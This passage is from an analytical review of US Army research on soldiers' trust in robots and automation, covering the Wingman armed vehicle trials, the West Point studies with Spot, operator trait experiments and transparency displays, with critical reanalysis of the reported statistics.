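The advice about handoffs has better support than the advice about displays. With voluntary handoffs, the transparent display has better averages on seven of the table's ten rows, although many of the differences are small. If those averages are correct, there is little reason to hide the panel. Offering it on request may not help either, since doing so did not improve decisions in Tatasciore and colleagues' experiments.

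The experiment also left out one option that Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo had suggested, in which automation announces a takeover and goes ahead unless the person objects. This might suit a pilot who is too busy to answer a prompt but would still want to stop a badly timed change. Vogl and colleagues acknowledge that testing only two kinds of handoff and two displays simplifies a choice with many intermediate settings.

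The researchers also point out that 24 aviators is a small sample, with few in mid-career, and that trust may take longer to develop than the experiment allowed. The desktop tasks involved no motion, danger or operational stress. The researchers want to repeat the work in more realistic simulators and then in aircraft, possibly including the laboratory's research Black Hawk helicopter. In flight, the automation could not read the next five seconds from a script, so its workload forecasts would sometimes be wrong, and pilots would have more reason to want to see the basis for them.

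## Soldiers and cadets with real robots in the field

The aviators in the handover experiment were experienced, but they worked at a desktop with automation that performed at a fixed level. Real robots can lose their radio link, freeze their operators' screens or point their guns too high. The Army began recording how crews respond to such problems in its Wingman programme, which developed an armed robotic vehicle controlled by a crew in a second vehicle.

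### The first crews to operate Wingman

Both Wingman vehicles were Humvees. One was the robot, and the other carried a crew of five: a driver, a commander, a sensor operator who found targets and marked them with a laser, an operator who drove the robot, and a gunner for the robot's weapon. The robot could follow a route of waypoints. Its fire-control software could detect possible targets, track the ones the gunner selected and keep the gun on them. The commander authorised each engagement, and the gunner pulled the trigger.

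In October 2018, four Soldiers and four Marines became the first service members to operate the robot, at Fort Benning in Georgia. The Soldiers formed one crew and the Marines another, each with an engineer as driver. *US Army Wingman Joint Capability Technology Demonstration (JCTD)* (Schaefer, Brewer and colleagues, 2019) reports the crews' comments and gunnery scores. After classroom and simulator training, both crews repeatedly ran a course of seven target engagements, each worth up to 100 points. They used no ammunition in some runs and blanks or live rounds in others. The table gives their total scores for three runs.

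| | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| No ammunition, 22 October | 519 | 477 |
| No ammunition, 25 October | 677 | 579 |
| Live rounds, 25 October | 563 | 327 |

Both crews improved over the week but did worse with live rounds. Without live rounds, the commander judged when a target was destroyed, so poor aim might not affect the crew's results. Faults also mattered more with live rounds. In the Soldiers' live run on 25 October, the gun jumped three times on the gunner's screen as he pulled the trigger, and it once fired at such a high angle that the crew had to cease fire. The Marines' gun kept firing after the gunner released the safety switch.

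Crew members said losing the connection to the robot damaged their trust in it, and that they felt unsafe with such an unreliable weapon. When the connection failed, they saw an error message with no instructions on what to do. They reported no information overload and asked for more information, although the laboratory's researchers had repeatedly worried about overload in their work on transparency.

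One apparent fault was a design choice. The crews' standard procedure was to disarm the gun after every engagement. If the gunner then pressed the switch that moves the gun, it went into a "surveillance mode" that raised the barrel while the camera stayed level. To a gunner who did not know about this mode, the upward jerk would have looked like a malfunction. The engineers had not expected anyone to disarm the gun so often, and they later disabled the mode.

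The crews also came to trust a function that did not yet work properly on the real robot. In the simulator, the gun could swing automatically to a target the sensor operator had marked. Both crews found this very helpful and asked to use it on the range, but the engineers advised against it because the real gun aimed at the wrong height. The crews therefore aimed by remote control throughout, so their complaints about the weapon concern a remote-controlled gun more than an autonomous one.

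### Measuring team trust at West Point

Comments made after a run can identify faults, but they do not track trust while a crew is working. *Human–Autonomy Teaming* describes a search for measures that might do so, conducted with West Point cadets in a simulator that ran Wingman's own software. The cadets worked in pairs, one driving the robot and the other firing its gun. A researcher who had been an Army master gunner commanded every crew.

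After five minutes of instruction and a practice run, each pair completed two exercises of five engagements each. Targets stayed in view for 100 seconds in the first exercise and for 50 seconds, the Army's standard, in the second. The researchers analysed results from 24 cadets.

The pairs averaged 61 points per engagement in the first exercise and 65 in the second, a little below the 70 needed to qualify. They qualified in 58 of 120 engagements. The researchers consider these results promising for the design of the display and the autonomy, since crews normally train for six months before a qualification exercise. But an expert gave the cadets the fire commands, and no pairs did the task without autonomy, so the scores do not show how much the autonomy helped.

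Cadets' average ratings of their readiness, their confidence and their trust in the robot's driving were between 5.3 and 5.8 out of 7. They trusted the weapon's autonomy less, even though the gun was simulated and could not hurt anyone. Those ratings averaged 4.4 among cadets who fired the gun and 4.6 among those who drove.

In the second exercise, crews that hit targets faster trusted the weapon's autonomy more (r = −0.63 between hit time and trust). The researchers call this correlation significant but report a p value of 0.060, although a correlation that strong among 12 crews should have a p value of about 0.03. Either way, it was one of many relationships they tested. The correlation also does not show that trust improved performance, because cadets who did well may have given the weapon some of the credit, as people did with the reconnaissance robot.

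The physical measures were harder to interpret. Software rated the cadets' facial expressions from video, while wristbands recorded their pulse, sweat and movement. In the second exercise, drivers whose faces the software rated as more disgusted tended to report more positive feelings on a questionnaire (r = 0.61). The researchers suggest that the drivers were frustrated by a monotonous task, but the software may have misread their faces. The researchers also trained an algorithm to tell from the wristband data whether a cadet was engaging a target. Its best accuracy, 63% compared with 50% for guessing, came from wrist movement, not pulse or sweat.

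The evidence about cohesion, or how closely team members feel connected, is weaker still. The researchers took positive correlations between questionnaire items as a sign of cohesion. But they calculated these separately for drivers and gunners, so the correlations show only that cadets who gave high ratings on one question also gave high ratings on others. To learn whether partners agreed, the researchers needed to compare each driver's answers with those of the gunner in the same crew. They describe their methods as exploratory, but the U.S. Army announced that crew members and artificial agents in the study "demonstrated trust and cohesion".

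### Live gunnery at Fort Carson

In 2020, the Army tested newer robotic combat vehicles with a platoon at Fort Carson in Colorado. *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles* (Brewer, Baker and colleagues, 2022) describes the first phase of this experiment, which included live-fire gunnery. The soldiers controlled the armed robots from inside modified armoured vehicles with new displays and all-round cameras. Four soldiers trained to operate the armoured vehicles, and eight trained as robot operators and gunners. They practised in simulation and then on the real vehicles.

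Four robot crews took part in the live-fire evaluation. Experienced evaluators timed how quickly each crew engaged its targets and scored seven engagements. A crew needed 70 points to qualify in each engagement. The second engagement was offensive and the others were defensive.

| Crew | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 89 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 689 |
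| 6 | 100 | 85 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 685 |
| 4 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 600 |
| 7 | 0 | 5 | 94 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 299 |

Brewer and colleagues report that the four crews qualified in 23 of their 28 engagements. Crew 7, the least experienced, had four of the five failures and was slow both to identify targets and to destroy them. The paper gives crew 3 a total of 684, but the crew's scores add up to 689, which is also consistent with the average reported for all four crews.

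The soldiers' opinions of the equipment were much less favourable than these scores might suggest. The table gives average ratings from the robot crews.

| | Robot operators | Robot gunners |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the cameras and other awareness systems (0 to 100) | 25.9 | 50.6 |
| Robot is intelligent (1 to 7) | 2.14 | 3.50 |
| Robot is safe (1 to 7) | 1.86 | 3.67 |
| Robot is trustworthy (1 to 7) | 1.57 | 3.50 |
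| Robot's autonomous capability (1 to 7) | 1.43 | 2.00 |
| Gunnery questionnaire (1 to 5) | 2.97 | 3.34 |

Every rating of the robot is below 4, the neutral point. The averages and standard deviations are consistent with seven sets of ratings from operators and six from gunners. Only eight soldiers served in these positions, so some must have answered more than once, perhaps after switching roles.

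The operators' average for trustworthiness was low because nearly all of them chose ratings at or near the bottom of the scale. With seven whole-number ratings, the published figures fit only five 1s, a 2 and a 4. For autonomous capability, they fit only six 1s and a 4. In each case, the single neutral answer accounts for most of the spread. With so few people, the gap between operators and gunners may reflect the views of particular soldiers as much as the demands of the two jobs.

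The soldiers in the armoured vehicles gave lower ratings on the gunnery questionnaire than the robot crews did, averaging 2.15 for operators and 2.66 for gunners. Brewer and colleagues think this was probably because the soldiers in the vehicles had little to do with the robots' driving or weapons during the exercise. If so, their ratings are weak evidence of whether the robots deserved trust.

### Good scores from crews that distrusted the robot

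Evaluators at Fort Carson scored crews on how well they dealt with targets, not on how they controlled the vehicle, so a crew could score well without trusting the robot's autonomy. For example, a crew would get full marks if an operator drove the robot into position by remote control and the gunner then hit every target in time. Soldiers chose to do many tasks by hand and were slow to take up the new technology, even after substantial training.

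The soldiers also had good reasons to be wary. In discussions after the exercises, they raised concerns about safety and reliability. The systems were new to them and still under development, and may not have made it clear what was wrong when something failed. Faults in the vehicle displays made it harder to know what was happening around the robot. The Army had also limited the robot's self-driving speed for safety, so a crew in a hurry had a reason to take over even if it trusted the self-driving completely.

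The speed limit also makes the rating for autonomous capability harder to interpret. A soldier who gave it a 1 might have meant that the self-driving was untrustworthy, or just that the vehicle could do very little by itself, which may have been true.

It is therefore unclear whether the soldiers trusted the robots too little. Low trust in an unreliable prototype is well calibrated, and driving it by hand is disuse only if the autonomy would have done better. Brewer and colleagues neither report how often the autonomous functions worked nor include runs in which crews had to use them, either of which would have helped settle the question. They also do not break down the trust ratings by crew, so readers cannot tell whether the two best crews trusted their robots more than crew 7 did.

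### Opinions that may spread within a crew

Gunners rated the robot's autonomous capability only 2.00 on average, although they did not use its self-driving themselves. Brewer and colleagues suggest that the operators may have influenced them. A gunner who repeatedly hears the operator complain about the self-driving could easily come to distrust it too.

Gunners could also have noticed for themselves that the robot was slow or had stopped, because they couldn't fire until it was in the right place. If opinions did spread, they spread unevenly, because gunners rated the robot's safety and trustworthiness almost two points higher than operators did. A better test would ask both soldiers to rate the robot before and after working together. If operators influence gunners, each gunner's ratings should move towards those of their own operator, and not just fall in every crew with a faulty robot.

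This matters to designers because most crew members never use most of the controls. If their trust in the robot comes from the operator, a display that explains the robot's driving to the operator could also change what the gunner thinks of it. A mistaken opinion could spread the same way if the rest of the crew has no evidence of their own.

### What the crews said to each other

Brewer and colleagues also analysed transcripts of four gunnery runs, using software that counts words in set categories. Words about perception, such as "look", "heard" and "saw", made up about 6% to 8% of the crews' speech, compared with about 2.7% in everyday writing and conversation. In the run with the lowest score, the share was about 4%. The researchers propose that such words could indicate how well a crew is working together, and possibly how much its members trust each other and the robot.

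The comparison has only four transcripts, so it depends largely on one bad run. The number of perception words may also result from performance, since a crew that cannot find its targets has fewer sightings to report. The link to trust is speculative because Brewer and colleagues do not report comparing the word counts with the trust ratings.

They also found that the better crews spoke more formally, which fits what happened at Fort Benning. Anthony Baker, who transcribed the two crews' speech there, told AFCEA, an association for military communications, that the Soldiers were "very rigid" about their communication structure. The Soldiers outscored the Marines every time the two crews did the same kind of run. However, all four Soldiers had already qualified in a related gunnery exercise, which could explain both their disciplined speech and their higher scores.

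### Cadets and a robot dog

The crews at Fort Benning and Fort Carson had to use their robots, at least by remote control. In a later study at West Point, which Heidi Segars and Ericka Rovira describe in an article for the academy's Modern War Institute, cadets could decide whether to use one. The robot was Spot, a four-legged machine made by Boston Dynamics that has all-round cameras and can climb stairs. The 357 cadets were on a summer leadership exercise, and about three in four had never used a robot in military training.

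Platoons met Spot when they got off a helicopter at the start of their mission. The researchers explained its features in only a couple of minutes and didn't suggest uses for it, to avoid influencing the cadets' choices. Cadets could then give it spoken orders, such as to crouch behind a tree or show them what was behind a vehicle. A researcher carried out these orders by remote control, so that Spot appeared to act by itself. Segars and Rovira explain that this kept the robot's behaviour reliable in an exercise that counted towards the cadets' grades.

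Some platoons had to raid a group of buildings. At first many cadets rolled their eyes at Spot, and some platoons abandoned it or kept it only as a backup. But many sent it ahead to scout, and some had it lead the way into buildings and check upper floors for danger. One cadet said Spot had prevented a casualty by passing through an area with a trip mine. Most cadets on the raid did not trust Spot enough to use it until near the end.

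Other platoons had to attack an enemy vehicle after a long walk through thick woods, and their opinions changed in the opposite direction. Some cadets were enthusiastic at first, and one compared Spot to the Terminator. They soon found that the robot was noisy enough to warn the enemy, struggled with the terrain and walked more slowly than they did, and they eventually abandoned it.

Leaving Spot behind in the woods was therefore a sensible response to its performance, since a loud robot that could not keep up was probably a liability. In the raid, its slow pace would have mattered less because it was already waiting near the buildings when the cadets arrived. Platoons that never gave it an order there may have missed out on useful help, which would be disuse. Segars and Rovira do not report how many platoons made each choice, or whether those that used Spot did better, so the scale of any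 disuse is unknown.

According to Segars and Rovira, getting to know Spot during a stressful exercise gave many cadets too much information to take in. They point out that training could prepare people to use a robot beforehand. The cadets had only a two-minute explanation on a landing zone, so their reactions are a poor guide to how soldiers would treat a machine they had practised with for months. But the short briefing is useful for studying first impressions, because the cadets knew little about Spot beyond what they saw it do.

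Spot was controlled remotely, which limits what the study can show about autonomous robots. A person interpreted every order, and an order such as "show us what's on the other side" takes some judgement to carry out. Cadets who came to rely on Spot were relying on that person's understanding, and a robot that interpreted the same orders itself might have lost their trust the first time it misunderstood one.

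*The Influence of Operator Trust on Human-Robot Interaction Within Teams* (2024), which appears to come from the same project, examined trust in the person controlling Spot. Team members who trusted the operator more also had a better opinion of the robot, trusted and relied on it more, and were more willing to use it in future exercises. This is consistent with the idea that gunners at Fort Carson took their view of the robot partly from its operator, but the same pattern would also appear if a successful mission made people think better of both.

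The researchers suggest that improving trust in operators could increase confidence in robots. That confidence could help a squad accept a good robot that few of its members have used. But a popular operator could also lead the squad to trust a bad one, so higher confidence would be an improvement only if the operator knew the robot's limits and told the squad about them.

### The Army's 2026 field trials

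In 2026, the Army tested autonomous systems in larger numbers. *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight* (Oliverio, 2026) describes Project Sandhills 2.0, an August test at Fort Bragg of how unmanned systems could help troops get through obstacles. Soldiers operated small Bumblebee V2 drones and planned their flight routes. The project also used autonomous trucks, obstacle-clearing robots, mine detectors and an anti-drone turret that needed a person's authorisation to engage. Soldiers and industry partners collected feedback to guide future designs, as the Wingman team had done at Fort Benning.

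*Army tests autonomous robots that hunt enemy targets* (Campbell and Slayton, 2026) describes a demonstration at Fort Knox on 15 October in which one operator supervised four self-driving off-road vehicles. One vehicle climbed a hill, detected a possible target and stopped, and two others moved up to support it before a simulated rocket strike. The operator could review what the vehicles had found and decide whether to launch an explosive drone at the possible target.

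These accounts describe how people used the machines, which does not show whether their trust was calibrated. At Fort Knox, an operator would have wrongly accepted the vehicles' judgment by approving a strike on something they had mistaken for an enemy, and wrongly rejected it by refusing to strike a real enemy. Researchers could measure both errors in a future trial by placing decoys among the real targets and recording the operator's decision on each.

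## How individuals differ in trusting and using robots

Soldiers who use the same robot can form very different opinions of it. Operators and gunners at Fort Carson rated their robots differently, and at West Point some platoons gave Spot jobs that others never tried. The task explains part of these differences, but people also differ in ability and attitude before they use a robot. If a short test could show who is likely to overtrust a robot or ignore it, the Army could use the test to select operators, train them differently or give them different displays.

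### What the meta-analyses found

Hancock, Billings and colleagues (2011), in *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, pooled earlier results on what makes people trust robots. They found 29 empirical studies from 1996 to 2010, of which 10 reported usable correlations and 11 reported usable differences between groups. They excluded decision aids that were not robots, such as Dzindolet's contrast detector. They grouped the influences on trust into three categories: the robot, the person and the environment, which included the team and the task.

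The table gives the average correlation with trust (r) and the average difference in trust between groups (d), measured in standard deviations.

| Factor | r | Studies | d | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All factors | 0.26 | 10 | 0.71 | 11 |
| Robot | 0.24 | 8 | 0.67 | 8 |
| Robot's performance | 0.34 | 5 | 0.71 | 2 |
| Robot's attributes, such as personality or closeness | 0.03 | 5 | 0.47 | 8 |
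| Person | 0.09 | 7 | −0.02 | 2 |
| Environment | 0.11 | 4 | 0.47 | 5 |

Hancock and colleagues concluded that the robot, especially its performance, matters most for trust. They found little evidence for human factors, partly, they said, because there were too few studies. The experimental figure for human factors is particularly weak. It combines two effects, +0.01 and −0.88, which average −0.02 only if the first study gets about 97% of the weight. With equal weights, the average would be −0.44, a moderate effect.

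Some traits may also affect trust more than the correlation of 0.09 suggests. Sampling error explained only about 11% of the variation between the human-factor results, so different traits probably have different effects, and those that raise trust can cancel out those that lower it when the results are combined.

In 2021, Hancock and other colleagues published an update, *Evolving Trust in Robots*. It kept the three categories, renaming the environment "context", and identified more factors that significantly influence trust. According to *Between Fear and Trust* (2022), a study of older adults and socially assistive robots, the update again found that the robot's attributes and performance influenced trust more than human factors did. But personality, culture, comfort with robots and expertise were now significant too, as were two new human factors: how well people expect the robot to perform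 and how satisfied they are with the interaction.

The two new factors, expected performance and satisfaction, partly measure the robot, so they are not traits in the usual sense. Someone who has watched a robot fail will expect less of it and be less satisfied. Expected performance is also close to trust itself, since people report on Schaefer's trust scale how often they expect the robot to act correctly.

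The 2011 analysis also relied almost entirely on ratings that people gave once, after an interaction, so it shows what correlates with trust but not who makes better decisions.

Some military anecdotes that seem to show differences between soldiers may instead reflect differences between robots. Hancock and colleagues mention a bomb-disposal unit that named its robot Sgt. Talon and gave it promotions and Purple Hearts. Soldiers in Iraq never used the armed SWORD robots in the field because malfunctions had made the robots move unexpectedly. Those malfunctions are enough to explain why the second group was more cautious, without assuming that the soldiers had different personalities.

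### Traits and how researchers measure them

The two RoboLeader experiments on reasons for route changes tested five traits. Participants took all the tests before they began the convoy task.

| Trait | Test | Why it might matter |
|---|---|---|
| Attentional control | 20 statements about one's ability to focus and switch attention | Helps a person check advice while doing other tasks |
| Spatial visualisation | Judging whether two drawings show the same cube, rotated | Helps a person search camera views |
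| Spatial orientation | 32 timed questions on finding one's bearings in a three-dimensional scene | Helps a person connect a map to the surroundings |
| Working memory | Remembering letters in order while judging whether sentences make sense | Keeps command's messages in mind until RoboLeader proposes a detour |
| Complacency potential | 16 scored statements about attitudes to automation | May make a person less likely to monitor automation and notice its failures |

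The researchers also asked about gaming experience, which could help people follow fast displays and handle several tasks at once, but they did not include it in their trait analyses.

A person's general propensity to trust machines should matter most at first, when they know little about a particular robot, and less as they gain experience with it. In 2011, Hancock and colleagues listed this propensity among the traits that had been studied too little, along with personality, self-confidence, operational experience and training. *A Meta-Analysis of Human Personality and Robot Acceptance in Human-Robot Interaction* (Esterwood, Essenmacher and colleagues, 2021) has since pooled the personality studies, but it covers acceptance of robots, which is a different outcome from calibrated trust.

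### The second RoboLeader experiment, trait by trait

All 60 participants in this experiment had information about both routes. The table gives the relationships Wright and colleagues report for people who scored higher on each trait. Some come from analyses of the full range of scores, and others from comparing people above and below the median.

| Higher score in | Route decisions | Awareness and target detection | Trust and usability ratings |
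|---|---|---|---|
| Complacency potential | Fewer right choices (p = 0.004), more wrong rejections (p = 0.010), fewer correct rejections (p = 0.008) | Noticed less around the convoy (p = 0.047), weaker foresight (r = −0.25) | Lower (p = 0.007) |
| Spatial orientation | More right choices (p = 0.041) | Better understanding (p < 0.001), better foresight (r = 0.27) | None reported |
| Attentional control | More right choices (p = 0.051) | None | None reported |
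| Working memory | Fewer wrong acceptances (p = 0.029) | Noticed more (p = 0.043), better understanding (p = 0.003) | None reported |
| Spatial visualisation | None | Found more targets (p = 0.003), better understanding (r = 0.27) | None reported |

Four traits were related to people's decisions, but only complacency potential was related to how they rated RoboLeader. People with better working memory accepted fewer wrong recommendations, but a trust questionnaire would not have identified these people.

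People who scored higher on complacency potential trusted RoboLeader less and rejected more of its good advice, although a complacent person should trust it more and accept more of its advice, good and bad. For every 10 points on the scale, people made about 2.8 fewer right choices and 2.3 more wrong rejections, which leaves only about 0.5 for extra wrong acceptances. So the scale mainly predicted disuse of good advice.

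A scoring problem may explain this. Wright and colleagues write that "strongly agree" scored 1 and "strongly disagree" scored 5, with negatively worded statements reversed. Under that scoring, the high scorers would be sceptical of automation, which would fit their low trust and wrong rejections but not the slight increase in wrong acceptances. The description of the scoring may also be mistaken.

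Complacency potential also complicates the experiment's main result, that reasons made little difference to people's choices. By chance, the group that saw hazards without times scored about four points higher on the complacency scale than the group that got no reasons. Based on the relationship between scores and right choices across all 60 people, this difference would have led the hazard group to make about one fewer right choice out of 18. Naming the hazards may therefore have helped a little more than the group averages show, but a difference of one choice between groups of 20 is too small to be reliable.

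### Why few of these results are secure

In the first RoboLeader experiment, complacency potential, attentional control, working memory and spatial orientation had no significant effect on route decisions. Spatial visualisation seemed to matter (p = 0.043), but the result missed the stricter threshold of 0.01 that the researchers had set for that test because the groups' scores varied by different amounts. Spatial visualisation had no effect on route decisions in the second experiment.

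Wright and colleagues had expected traits to matter more in the second experiment because it would be more mentally demanding. But average workload ratings were almost identical in the two experiments, at about 64, so chance is at least as good an explanation for the change as mental demand.

People with better spatial visualisation found more targets in both experiments, but this result concerns searching camera views, not whether to follow a robot's advice.

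The number of tests is another problem. In the second experiment, Wright and colleagues made 20 comparisons between high and low scorers. If no trait mattered, about one comparison would be significant at the 0.05 level by chance. Five were, so some of the effects are probably real, but it's hard to know which. Only the link between spatial orientation and understanding would remain significant after a standard correction for 20 tests.

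Splitting people into high and low groups at the median makes real differences even harder to detect. It treats someone just above the middle as equal to the highest scorer, and as different from someone just below. If scores follow a bell curve, this shrinks a correlation by about a fifth, which reduces statistical power as much as discarding a third of the participants. For example, working memory predicted wrong acceptances when the researchers used everyone's exact score, but the high and low groups did not differ significantly on the same decisions.

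The cut-off between low and high complacency also differed between samples. A score of 38 counted as low in the first experiment and high in the second, so the Army could not apply either experiment's cut-off to a new recruit.

### Attentional control and how much automation people want

In *Calibrating Adaptable Automation to Individuals*, Thropp, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2018) tested whether people who find it hard to manage their attention want more help from automation. In this Army-administered research, 303 students filled in the attentional control questionnaire and said how much computer assistance they would want in an imaginary detection task. The lowest-scoring quarter wanted 67.5% assistance and the highest-scoring quarter wanted 61.5%, a small but significant difference.

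Eighteen students from each of these quarters then had to distinguish brief lines on a screen and brief tones in their earphones from slightly longer ones, with software available that was right 90% of the time. They could work unaided, answer first and then see the software's suggestion, or let the software answer and veto its mistakes. Hardly anyone used a further option that applied different rules to the left and right sides.

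Students low in attentional control let the software answer 44% of the time, compared with 29% for those high in it. They worked unaided 14% of the time, compared with 30%. But the interaction between attentional control and the choice of level was far from significant (F = 0.59). The paper's summary describes attentional control as "inversely proportional" to the preferred level of automation, a much stronger claim than the evidence supports.

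A preference for more help would matter most if it matched a need for more help. In a second experiment, the researchers gave 32 other students a fixed level of help. Students whose software answered by default told targets from non-targets better than those who answered first (a d′ of 2.27 compared with 1.77). This advantage did not depend significantly on attentional control, so there was no sign that students with high and low attentional control needed different levels of help. However, students with high attentional control were more reluctant to call something a target.

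The students might have done even better if they had never overruled the software. Software that is right about 90% of both targets and non-targets has a d′ of about 2.6, which is higher than the average for the students who could overrule it. Like Dzindolet's students, these students seem to have replaced some of a good aid's answers with worse ones of their own.

Thropp and colleagues also report that people performed better when they were assigned a level of automation than when they could choose one. However, this result compares two separate experiments. Half the students with an assigned level had the more automated one throughout, while students with a choice used it only about a third of the time. The extra automation could explain the difference in performance.

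### Soldiers, civilians and experience

Few studies give soldiers and civilians the same task with the same robot, and few compare soldiers of different ranks. Wang and colleagues came closest to comparing soldiers with civilians in their reconnaissance-robot experiments, which gave similar tasks to West Point cadets and to people recruited online.

The cadets trusted the faulty robot less than the civilians did, yet without explanations they followed more of its advice (89% compared with 74%). Military training might make people suspicious of a machine but still inclined to follow its reports. But unlike the civilians, the cadets also had a time limit, met a new robot in every mission, and received wrong advice in 20% of buildings instead of about 17%. Both groups made many more correct decisions when the robot stated its confidence.

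Experience is hard to separate from other differences between soldiers. At Fort Carson, the least experienced of four crews had the worst gunnery scores, but four crews are too few to tell whether inexperience was the cause. Experience could also raise or lower trust, depending on whether the prototypes a soldier had used were reliable. A meta-analysis may combine both kinds of experience under "expertise".

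### Selecting, training and adapting by trait

A trait only has to predict performance to be useful for selecting operators. In the second RoboLeader experiment, complacency potential had one of the stronger relationships with route choices, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.37. If that figure were accurate, choosing the half of candidates with better complacency scores would raise the average from about 13.3 to 14.3 right choices out of 18. About 38% of those chosen would still belong to the worse-performing half. In the first experiment, naming the hazard raised the average by 1.6 right choices without excluding anyone.

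Even that gain is probably an overestimate. An experiment with 60 people can reliably detect only correlations of about 0.35 or more, so weaker ones tend to reach significance only when chance inflates them. The same scale predicted nothing in the first experiment.

Adapting displays to individuals needs stronger evidence, because it requires that a trait change which display works best. If people with good spatial orientation do better with every display, everyone should get the best display regardless of their score. Wright and colleagues tested for such interactions in both experiments and found none that were significant. They still describe high and low scorers as responding differently to reasons, because the gap between them was significant in some groups and not in others, but this doesn't show that the gap changed. The experiments could easily have missed a real interaction, since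 one of the groups compared had only five people.

Chen and Terrence found that misses hurt the performance of gunners with low attentional control more than false alarms did. This is still the best candidate for adapting alerts to individual soldiers. An army could lower the alert threshold for those gunners, but the result comes from very small groups.

Separate training courses for soldiers who score low and high on a trait would be justified only if there were evidence that a particular kind of training helps low scorers more, and none of these trait experiments varied training. Hancock and colleagues call for training that encourages trust in specific robots from the design stage onwards. If the robot is unreliable, such training would produce overtrust whatever the soldier's traits.

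In a convincing test, researchers would choose one trait and one prediction in advance, use every participant's exact score, and then replicate the result with soldiers. Detecting a correlation of 0.2 with 80% power requires about 190 people, and detecting a correlation of 0.09, the 2011 average for human factors, requires nearly 1,000. A single laboratory would struggle to recruit that many soldiers for a three-hour simulation, but the Army could add short trait tests to exercises it already runs, as the West Point researchers did with Spot and 357 cadets.

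## Which designs reduce overtrust, disuse or both

Selecting or training soldiers by trait doesn't change the robot, whereas a better display or alert could help everyone who uses it. Experiments often judge a design by whether it makes people trust the machine more, which is a poor test.

### Why raising trust is not enough

A design that raises trust without helping people judge particular recommendations tends to reduce disuse but increase overtrust, because people accept more advice, both good and bad. Explaining the detector's errors had this effect on the students in Dzindolet's study.

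In Tatasciore and colleagues' first experiment, students accepted 88% of the Recommender's correct advice with low transparency and 92% with high, but they became no better at telling good advice from bad. Their average acceptance rates and bias imply that they also accepted roughly 28% of the bad advice with low transparency and 33% with high, although the experiment was too small to confirm that increase. Over 100 missions with an 80% reliable aid, that would mean accepting about three more correct recommendations and one more wrong one. High transparency is worthwhile unless a wrong acceptance does more than about three and a half times as much harm as a wrong rejection.

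The limit depends heavily on the robot's reliability. If the same percentages held for a robot that was right 95% of the time, a wrong acceptance could be almost 17 times as harmful as a wrong rejection before the change did more harm than good. For a robot that was right 60% of the time, it could be only about 1.3 times as harmful. More trust is therefore probably good when the robot is a very reliable route planner, but could be disastrous when it is a mediocre target classifier.

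Trust can also rise without changing what people do. In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, an explanation of an automated aid raised trust from 5.03 to 5.49 on a seven-point scale. People followed 88% of the aid's advice with the explanation and 86% without it, not a significant difference. They followed 71% of its wrong advice, and the explanation did not change that either. The aid was right 87% of the time, so they must have followed about 89% of its correct advice. The explanation therefore raised trust among people whose main problem was overtrust.

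In Gegoff and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the full calculation reduced wrong rejections without raising trust. Trust depended instead on the Recommender's reliability, averaging 3.14 out of 5 for the version that was right 90% of the time and 2.30 for the one that was right 65% of the time.

### The designs compared

The table compares each design with a plainer or alternative version in the same experiment. "No clear change" means any difference was not statistically significant, and a dash means there is no result to compare.

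| Design | Experiment | Wrong acceptance | Wrong rejection | Workload | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability disclosure (confidence labels) | Recommender, 131 students | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
| Status display | Squad robot, 45 students | Not measured | Not measured | No clear difference from fuller displays | — |
| Reasoning | IMPACT, first experiment | Fell | Fell | No clear change | No clear change |
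| Reasoning | RoboLeader, hazard named, one route | Fell by about two-thirds | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
| Reasoning and projected effects | Recommender, up to six experiments pooled | No clear change | Fell | Fell | Fell |
| Predictions with uncertainty | IMPACT, follow-up | Not tested separately | Not tested separately | No clear change | Rose by a few seconds |
| Explanations from the robot's model (stated confidence) | Reconnaissance robot, online | Fell from about 57% to 28% | Fell from about 22% to 4% | — | — |
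| Alert threshold low enough to cause many false alarms | Tanks marked in pictures, 140 people | Rose | Rose | More fatigue with misses | Fell |
| Voluntary handoff | 24 Army aviators | Not measured | Not measured | No clear change | — |

Only the reasons given in IMPACT and the reconnaissance robot's stated confidence clearly reduced both overtrust and disuse. Both gave people information that differed between good and bad recommendations. No experiment separately tested whether status displays, predictions with uncertainty or voluntary handoffs reduced either error. The evidence for them comes from trust ratings, awareness, gaze or overall accuracy.

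Reasoning has three rows because its effect depended on the task, and part of the difference may come from how much room there was to improve. People using RoboLeader without reasons rejected only 7% of its correct advice, so naming the hazard could reduce disuse only slightly. The Recommender's users had plenty of overtrust left to reduce. Gegoff and colleagues' participants still accepted 35% of the wrong recommendations from the more reliable version and 24% of those from the less reliable one, even when they could see the full calculation.

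The full calculation did save them effort. Correct decisions took 13.5 seconds on average, compared with 18.0 seconds with the final scores alone, and workload fell from 57.6 to 53.0 out of 100. A design that reduces overtrust may lose some of that benefit. *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (2023) tested a mission-planning system that had people observe the information behind its plans. Their workload rose, but they were less prone to overreliance, and the team did better when the AI was unreliable. Having people interact more with the suggested plan itself was less successful. When the AI was always right, this interaction raised their workload and lowered their trust in the AI and their shared awareness with it.

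### What the reviews add

The largest review of these outcomes is *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* by van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022). They screened 1,575 articles and kept 17 experimental studies, about half of them military. Five of the nine studies that measured situation awareness found some improvement with more transparency, though in two of those five the result depended on the display or the questionnaire. Workload rose in two studies and fell in four. Only five of the 17 studies measured all three of awareness, workload and performance.

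The benefits were clearest when people had to respond to an agent's proposals, or supervise it and step in when necessary. Studies in which people only monitored an agent, including most of the squad-robot experiments, rarely measured performance, so they provide little evidence for or against a benefit.

Van de Merwe and colleagues report that none of the studies they reviewed found less accurate decisions with more transparency. This is hard to accept as it stands because one of the studies they count as an improvement appears to be the 2021 Recommender experiment in which greater transparency made people worse at telling good advice from bad. They may have used a different comparison from that experiment. They also left out technical reports, where the Army Research Laboratory published much of its work.

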